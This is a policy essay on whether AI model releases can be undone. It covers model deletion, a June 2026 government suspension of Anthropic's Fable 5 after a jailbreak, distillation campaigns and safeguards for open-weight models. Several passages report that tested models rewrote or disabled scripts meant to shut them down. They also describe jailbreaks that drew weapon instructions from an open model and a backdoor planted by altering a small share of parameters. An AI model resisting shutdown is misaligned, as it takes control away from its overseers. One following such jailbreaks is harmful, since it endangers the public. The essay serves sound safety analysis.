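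The companies kept their staff and general methods, and could build new models with data they had obtained lawfully. Everalbum, by then trading as Paravision, said it had already released a face-recognition model made without the app users' photos, so the order took away a product of unlawful data without ending the company's ability to build face recognition.

That outcome suits consumer law, where the aim is to stop a company profiting from data it should not have had, but it would be a poor result if the ability itself were the danger. A sworn statement would also offer less protection in that case, because a single forgotten copy of the model could defeat the purpose of the order. A forgotten copy of Kurbo's algorithms would have done little harm.

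A developer trying to destroy a model could realistically miss a copy. Training produces many saved versions of a model, and staff make further copies for backups, tests and different data centres. OpenAI missed one saved version when it shut down the models involved in the Hugging Face breach.

Good security would make deletion more credible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confining a model's weights to a few physical locations, mainly so that inspectors can monitor its use. Inspectors would also have fewer places to search when confirming its destruction. If every copy is encrypted and the developer keeps the keys in one place, destroying the keys makes all the copies unreadable, including forgotten ones. This fails if anyone has ever saved an unencrypted copy, so the developer must have controlled copying from the start of training.

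### What survives deletion

If a company deleted every copy it held of a dangerous model, it and others would still have much of what they need to make another.

| What survives | Where it is | Can a deletion order reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The developer's servers and backups | Yes, if the order covers it |
| Training data | The developer's storage, commercial suppliers and the public internet | Only the developer's copies |
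| Methods | Documents, messages, records of experiments and people's memories | Only the written part |
| Staff knowledge | Employees, who may join a rival | No |
| Stolen copies | Unknown | No |
| Proof that the model can be built | Anyone who has heard of it | No |

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that methods are so hard to contain because they are spread through an organisation, while developers can gather weights in one place. A person can give away some of these methods in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. If the model was ever on sale, competitors may also have copied some of its abilities through distillation. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that US agencies accuse Chinese companies of using this technique.

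Even if every technical secret stays safe, rivals can benefit from learning that a dangerous model has been built. They no longer have to consider that the approach might fail, so they can justify spending more on it. A government could keep the model's existence secret, but then people who need to prepare would get no warning.

Deletion would still remove the file that a thief most wants and force the developer to pay for the training again. The second attempt would probably be faster and cheaper, since the staff would know which experiments to skip. Deletion may gain the government only a few months unless it also stops the developer from retraining.

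### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them up completely. It had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. In 1990 and 1991, workers took the bombs apart and melted down the enriched uranium. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993.

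Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the sites, interviewed staff and compared production records with the uranium in storage. They found no indication that any was missing. South Africa had destroyed thousands of technical documents before the announcement, which made the bombs harder to rebuild but also made the programme's history harder to check. A government that ordered an AI company to destroy its code and records would face the same trade-off.

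After the programme ended, South Africa kept the uranium, under international inspection, and the engineers kept their knowledge. But engineers can't make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very difficult to produce.

A trained model contains no physical material that inspectors can measure to detect theft. Each South African bomb used roughly 55 kilograms of enriched uranium, so stealing enough for another would have left the stockpile short. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so inspectors could account for every known copy and still miss one made secretly.

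South Africa also wanted to convince other countries that its weapons were gone, so it helped the inspectors. A company that has just lost a product worth billions might have the opposite motive. A deletion order would also leave the company with its chips, which an inspector could find easier to watch than its files. Chips are physical objects, like uranium, so inspectors can count them, and training a replacement model would take thousands of them for weeks or months.

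## Can a hosted release be taken back?

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. The shutdown took only hours, but users could keep the answers they had already saved.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

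At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models that evening. Its older models stayed available.

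Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide because it had no way to check its users' nationality. The department had not ordered a complete shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to check, US citizens and permanent residents could have kept using the model, including any criminals among them.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until the department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

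### The legal basis

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government did not publish its order, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June. The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. The department had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

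The department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation that applies when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation poorly fits an order covering every foreign national, including citizens of US allies. The department also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

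It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

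The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer of technology because of distillation, in which a user who asks enough questions can copy some of the model's abilities. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, yet the rules do not treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

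Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. He suggests that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they help someone build or use equipment for cyberattacks. But this would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking all foreign use. He notes that the weights are the clearest case of a controlled technology, but controlling them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

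An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, before these questions were settled. The government had shown that it could get a model taken offline in an evening, but another developer could still challenge a similar order in court.

### The dispute over the evidence

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Bove, citing Politico, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

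Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is much milder. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company said it had received only verbal evidence. It understood that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Anthropic later studied Amazon's report with the government and published its findings in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration.

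These results are hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of a cyber weapon. They also suggest that the suspension did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could use other models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so someone else might have got more from Fable 5 with the same method. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of the model's unique hacking abilities, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of them.

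Each side's main source has a reason to be biased. Sacks has publicly attacked Anthropic for years of supposed political bias and fear-mongering, and Anthropic wanted its product available again. Amazon's involvement somewhat strengthens the government's case, because as a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

The government has said less about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation. He said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked about the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the same department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards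 and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

Four members of the House, from both parties, had already asked for the technical evaluations in a letter published on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. In August, one of the four, Ted Lieu, called for an AI "kill switch" in the article *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

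The disagreement arises partly because there is no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low for added ability and breadth. But it might score high for ease of use if a user only had to ask the model to fix some code. An official who looked mainly at ease of use could be alarmed by a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

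To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Even if a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to use a technique, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. Anthropic says the information that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and a user who repeats a blocked request a hundred times should be easy to notice. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks in general.

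The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. This is hard to avoid because a programmer fixing a flaw and an attacker looking for one may ask the same question. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained about the blocking before the suspension.

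### Harm that remains after a shutdown

Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the three days when Fable 5 was first available. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, all of it involved weaker Claude models. Those cases still show how much an attacker can do before a developer cuts off access.

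Several of the break-ins involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one, the attackers began stealing data in bulk within hours of first getting in. In another, they started with a single stolen credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records.

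Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking spy who used Claude to build malicious software and rebuild it automatically whenever security products detected it. Cutting off the spy's access to Claude stops the rebuilding, but it doesn't remove the software from computers already infected, because the software runs without Claude.

Attacks that need the model at every step are easier to stop. AI carried out or directed most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's report, so many of the attackers would have had to slow down or find another model once they lost access. Shutting down a model helps least when the user needs only one answer. If a model supplies a missing step in making a weapon, the user can write it down and no longer needs the model.

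Foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of other people's conversations with US models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The original users may have had legitimate accounts and done nothing suspicious. The developer can close the buyers' accounts, but the buyers would still have the logs.

Hosting does help a developer find out what went wrong. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. After a withdrawal, it could search those records for attacks and warn the victims.

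### The scale of distillation

Distillation is a common and often legitimate way to make smaller, cheaper models. US developers object when competitors violate the terms of service to collect their models' answers in bulk. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all for Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first set and accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US think tank SCSP, includes later figures for Alibaba. Anthropic's newest count, also for Alibaba, appeared in September in a Reuters report carried by WDEZ.

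| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added. The large increase may partly reflect better detection. SCSP cautions that the counts are the developer's own allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

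Other accusers have come forward, though. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI named six Chinese companies and said the practice went back to at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies said the companies had also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot later that month. China's commerce ministry rejects the US allegations as groundless and says developers everywhere, including in the US, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

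Copying on this scale could make even a brief release hard to undo. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Alibaba's reported traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. At that rate, a company could match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in a little over an hour. In three days, the time between Fable 5's release and its suspension, it could collect about nine million, more than half the total for all three companies in February.

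### How much ability distillation transfers

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gains by copying a model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with a small open-weight model of about three billion parameters. On school-level maths problems, the model scored about 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked answers from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. On harder problems, the same approach raised its score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

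Distillation therefore transferred much of the easier skill but little of the harder one. However, the experiment trained a very small model and did not use the strongest commercial models as teachers. A large Chinese developer would start with a much better model of its own. The tests also measured maths, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking.

US officials have reason to stress the threat, but a White House memo in April said the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Reuters reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Its article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried by The Straits Times, reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a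 smaller model but developers still need advanced computing power.

Specialists disagree about how much of China's recent progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains and says test scores alone can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

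A partial copy can still be dangerous if it includes the skills that make the original dangerous. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, all of which are useful for hacking. Fable 5's filters block many answers about cyberattacks, which makes those answers harder to copy directly, but a competitor could still copy general coding skill from harmless requests. Anthropic also warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

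Developers have few proven ways to make a model's answers less useful for copying it. *DistillGuard* (2026) tried nine defences on three tests of the copying model's ability. Only one of the 27 combinations made a substantial difference. Hiding the original model's step-by-step reasoning cut the copy's gain on a maths test by more than half. The experiment used two models from the same family, and no copier tried to get around the defences, so results could differ elsewhere. For now, a developer's main protection is to detect and close the accounts doing the copying.

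### When a recall would work

The June suspension cut off access partly because Anthropic obeyed. The company had resisted an informal request, but it followed a legal order it considered mistaken. A US court can enforce such an order against a US company. The government would have had far less influence over a developer in China serving the model from its own data centres. The order must also have the right scope. An export control aimed at foreigners would do little to stop American attackers if a US developer could check users' nationality and keep serving Americans.

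The government also learned of the jailbreak quickly, because Amazon's researchers were looking for one and reported it. Criminals who find a jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker spent about three weeks using a stolen key to an AI service to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a real customer, which can make the attacker's use look legitimate.

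How quickly a developer detects misuse can matter far more than how quickly it shuts the model down. Suppose criminals use a new model to break into one organisation every three hours. If the developer takes three days to notice and another six hours to take the model offline, the criminals reach 26 organisations. Halving the detection time would spare 12 of them, while halving the shutdown time would spare one.

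The example assumes that the attacks continue at a steady pace and stop when the model is shut down. If the criminals use the model to write software that spreads by itself, the number of victims can keep rising after the shutdown. A quick recall prevents new misuse of the model, but it can't contain what the criminals have already made. It also can't stop a rival that has already collected enough of the model's answers to train its own.

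Hosted release is therefore reversible for dangers that develop over days or weeks and need continued access to the model. For faster or self-sustaining dangers, a government would have to rely on testing and safeguards before release. That is difficult, since Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon found a way around some of them.

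### The cost of a recall

A government must also be willing to order a recall, which does more damage the more people depend on the model. Anthropic said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people by the time of the order. The company had just filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that investors might doubt its ability to keep up with competitors if the government kept restricting its models.

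Some users who lost access were defending computer systems. Mythos 5's partners had no access to the model for two weeks, although the government's concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein points out.

The order also did political damage, because many people doubted the government's motives. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on military and surveillance uses. The Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. When the June order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. A government that appears to be punishing one company will find it harder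 to persuade others that a recall is about safety.

Even so, the threat of another recall gives the government some influence. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and more time with its technical staff.

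The June suspension was a fairly easy case, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. After a year of use, hospitals, banks and government agencies might have built a model into their daily work. An order covering every model of similar ability would also leave them with no close substitute. The developer could still switch the model off in an evening, but officials would have to weigh the danger against the damage from the shutdown.

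## Can an open-weight release be taken back?

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled every copy. If it had published the weights, the order to switch the model off would not have stopped downloaded copies from working.

Downloaded copies work without an account or an internet connection, and people can pass them on. The developer can take down its download page, but it has no full list of who holds copies. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and a government persuades 99% of them to delete it, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can share it again.

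### What the developer loses

For copies outside its own service, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, repair a weakness or refuse a dangerous customer.

In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If the hackers ran their own copy, DeepSeek had no account to close and no record of their prompts.

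Fixes don't reach downloaded copies either. Mindgard, another security company, spent a week bypassing the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, until the model gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and had heard nothing back, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hosted models have jailbreaks too, but Anthropic put a new filter in front of Fable 5 within three weeks. Moonshot could do the same on its own service, but people with older copies would have to install a fix themselves, and an attacker has no reason to.

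A model also loses part of its protection as soon as its weights are published. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and the published weights retain that training. But the filters that screen questions and answers are separate software that stays on the developer's servers.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested DeepSeek's August flagship with and without guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no say in its design or findings. Under determined jailbreak attempts, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding guardrails raised its resistance to attack by between 18.2 and 47.3 points. In a separate test, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down, doing so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The model often seemed to recognise that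 it was in a test, so the shutdown figures are less reliable.

This model was not especially dangerous. Concordia AI found that it could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The tests used a hosted interface, so they don't show what the model would do if its weights were altered. Many people alter models' weights and share the results. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for those modified not to refuse requests, though many are probably variants of the same few originals.

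Altered copies can also endanger the people who use them. Microsoft and the chip company NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that modifying or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its abilities intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). In a controlled experiment by two other companies, changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker can trigger later. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to check a cryptographic signature that proves a file matches the original. This check protects companies from using a tampered copy by mistake, but it doesn't stop people from using one deliberately.

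### What a government can still do

A government can make a published model harder to obtain or run, but each of its options leaves a gap.

| Measure | Whom it would hinder | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the files from large hosts | New users who look in the obvious places | Anyone who has a copy or knows someone who does |
| Ban companies or public bodies from using the model | Organisations that obey the law | Criminals and foreign states |
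| Make cloud companies check who rents their chips and for what | Attackers without their own hardware | Groups with their own chips or a provider abroad |
| Restrict sales of advanced chips | Countries and groups that still lack them | Owners of chips already sold, and users of smaller models |

Governments have mostly responded by banning use of the models. The United States, Australia and the Czech Republic have restricted or banned DeepSeek in government systems, according to ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*. In July 2026, some US officials were considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models, PPC Land reported. Such bans can protect users from hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier, but they offer almost no protection from attackers, who are already breaking the law.

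The administration also weighed sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Sanctions might discourage future releases, but they can't affect copies of models already released. An article in Just Security predicts that attempts to control who can get an open model will generally be "porous and ineffective."

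Hardware is the most promising place to intervene. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. This approach suits the largest models because they need many chips. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. But the number needed falls as chips improve and developers compress models. If it halved every year, 64 chips would become eight after three years, and the weights would still be in circulation.

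The government can also reduce the damage by getting software makers to fix the flaws a hacking model can find. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that a similar approach would work in biology. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while building defences would take years at best.

A government can't count on restricting the hardware for long, so most of its influence comes before a developer publishes the weights. Several developers have tried to make publishing them safer.

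### Safeguards that survive retraining

One approach is to train a model to refuse harmful requests in a way that later training can't undo. Early safeguards could be removed with a few steps of retraining, each a small adjustment of the weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method called TAR. They reported that its safeguards held after hundreds of steps of retraining, while the model kept its harmless abilities.

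That was a real improvement, but an attacker with the weights can run as many training steps as their computing resources allow and try again after every failure. They also don't have to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simpler methods still get past safeguards of this type when the harmful knowledge remains in the model, and proposed a stronger defence that makes both retraining and the simpler attacks less successful.

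A developer that releases a model's weights today can't know which methods attackers will have in two years, and it can't strengthen the safeguards in copies people have already downloaded. Unlike a hosted model's safeguards, which only have to last until the next update, these have to last for as long as the model is dangerous.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never learns how to do something harmful, removing its refusals can't bring that knowledge out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, proposed filtering dangerous material out of the data for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of what it knows from huge quantities of text. An attacker would then have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise than removing refusals.

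In 2026 Chinese developers began to filter the training data of some of their strongest models. Moonshot removed material related to hacking from both the text Kimi K3.1 Pro learned from and the tasks it practised on, while trying to preserve general coding skill. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version trained without filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody has independently verified the results.

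Filtering raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, which anyone could already download, so the measures slowed the growth of hacking ability in Moonshot's published models but didn't stop it.

Hacking may be an especially hard skill to keep out of a model by filtering its training data. A model that understands code well enough to repair it has learned much of what it needs to attack it, even if texts about attacks were removed. Making a biological weapon depends more on specialised knowledge, which should be easier to filter out. Even then, a user could give the model the missing documents, and a model with strong general reasoning might be able to use them.

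Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, an open model it released on 4 November. It filtered out material on writing attack code, reverse engineering (working out how finished software functions) and penetration testing (authorised break-ins to test security), according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Security professionals need these skills too, so the filter makes the model less useful to some defenders. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can completely remove the risk.

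### Training gpt-oss for harm

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers acted as attackers and made separate versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release these versions.

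OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The harmful versions trained for the test did not reach that level in either of the two fields tested. They also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High.

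OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add slightly to these abilities but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests for harmful capability, and the company released the weights.

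This is a much stronger test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions. OpenAI had some of the best training methods in the industry, so few attackers in 2025 could have got more out of the model. However, the company ran the test and made the decision itself, and it had an interest in the outcome. The result could also become outdated, because attackers can apply methods and software tools developed after August 2025 to the same weights, and OpenAI can't respond by withdrawing the model.

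Of OpenAI's two questions, the one about High capability sets a fixed ceiling, whatever competitors do. The other, which compares the model with other open models, becomes easier to pass each time a competitor publishes a stronger one.

### The case for openness

Open weights have many defenders, including companies that make money from closed models. On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open weights. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies had signed it by early August, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Many signatories sell the chips or computing power that open models run on, so they have a commercial interest in keeping open weights unrestricted, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

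The letter says attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate the July attack supports this. So does the June suspension, because organisations defending their systems with Mythos 5 could have kept using a downloaded model. Being able to recall a model protects the public when the recall is justified, but it also creates a single point of failure for everyone who depends on the model.

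Openness also helps researchers. To study how to strengthen safeguards against retraining or detect backdoors, they need a model they can modify. Fangcun's Li argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that limited access to closed models holds back independent study. But not all outside testing needs the weights. Fangcun tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through its public interface, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, without money or special access from the developer. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown.

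The economic argument for publishing a model is that any company with servers can then offer it to customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt the model to their needs. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, proposes that US developers publish capable models on a regular schedule once the models pass independent risk tests. In return, the developers would get legal protection to cooperate on security.

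These benefits count for more if publication adds little danger. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If criminals can get the same help from a search engine or a model they have already downloaded, withholding another one denies the public its benefits and prevents hardly any harm. Under this test, critics also have to say what they are comparing a model with. Showing that an open model can explain how to make a poison proves little unless someone checks how easily people could have found the explanation elsewhere.

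Amodei disputes the claim about defence. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, and he wrote that broad access seems at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He says he has never supported a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous abilities "a public good", Axios reported. He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). He acknowledges that Anthropic, which sells closed models, would gain from restrictions on open ones, but that doesn't make his argument about biology wrong. Quick defenders can install a software fix in days, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution.

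### Small risks that add up

A series of releases can be dangerous as a whole even if every model in it passes a marginal-risk test, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a government accepts any model that raises the expected damage from misuse by no more than 10% over what is already possible. Ten releases that each raised it by the full 10% would multiply the expected damage by about 2.6, and 20 would multiply it by about 6.7.

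A government could prevent this by measuring every release against a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024. That works if the government controls all the publishers. But if a foreign company has already released a model with the same abilities, the domestic company's copy adds little danger, and blocking it would protect nobody. Although the marginal test gives the right answer for that one decision, every company can reason the same way about the others, so none of them has a reason to stop.

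The June suspension showed that one country's restraint may have little effect on other countries. According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone download and use it, and advertised it as a model without borders. GLM-5.2 was not necessarily as capable as the models the US government had restricted, but open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in hacking ability, according to a UK government study cited by The Decoder.

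The alternative is to judge a model by what it can do, regardless of what else is available. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by their absolute capabilities rather than by how far they lag behind American ones. A model that could help a small group cause a pandemic would then be too dangerous to publish even if it were the second-best of its kind. An absolute limit provides a stopping point, which the marginal test lacks. But a company that observes the limit alone loses customers without making anyone much safer, so the limit needs agreement among publishers or a government that can bind them.

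Marginal risk is a good guide when the worst plausible damage from a mistaken release is tolerable. The absolute limit is safer for abilities that could kill very large numbers of people, because nobody can reverse the release that finally crosses it.

### What publishers now do before release

Until recently, most Chinese developers published their weights without publishing safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found that only 3.6%, or about 31, had published safety test results, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Developers may test more than they publish. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had already been privately evaluating its models for severe risks.

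Their practice changed quickly in the second half of 2026.

| Developer and model | Known steps before release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 (August) | Security reviews, and warnings to organisations about flaws in their systems | Published |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Removal of hacking material from training | Promised by 4 November |
| Tencent, Hy4 (November) | Removal of offensive hacking material from training | Published |
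| Alibaba, latest flagship Qwen | Reduced offensive and improved defensive abilities | Withheld for the full version |

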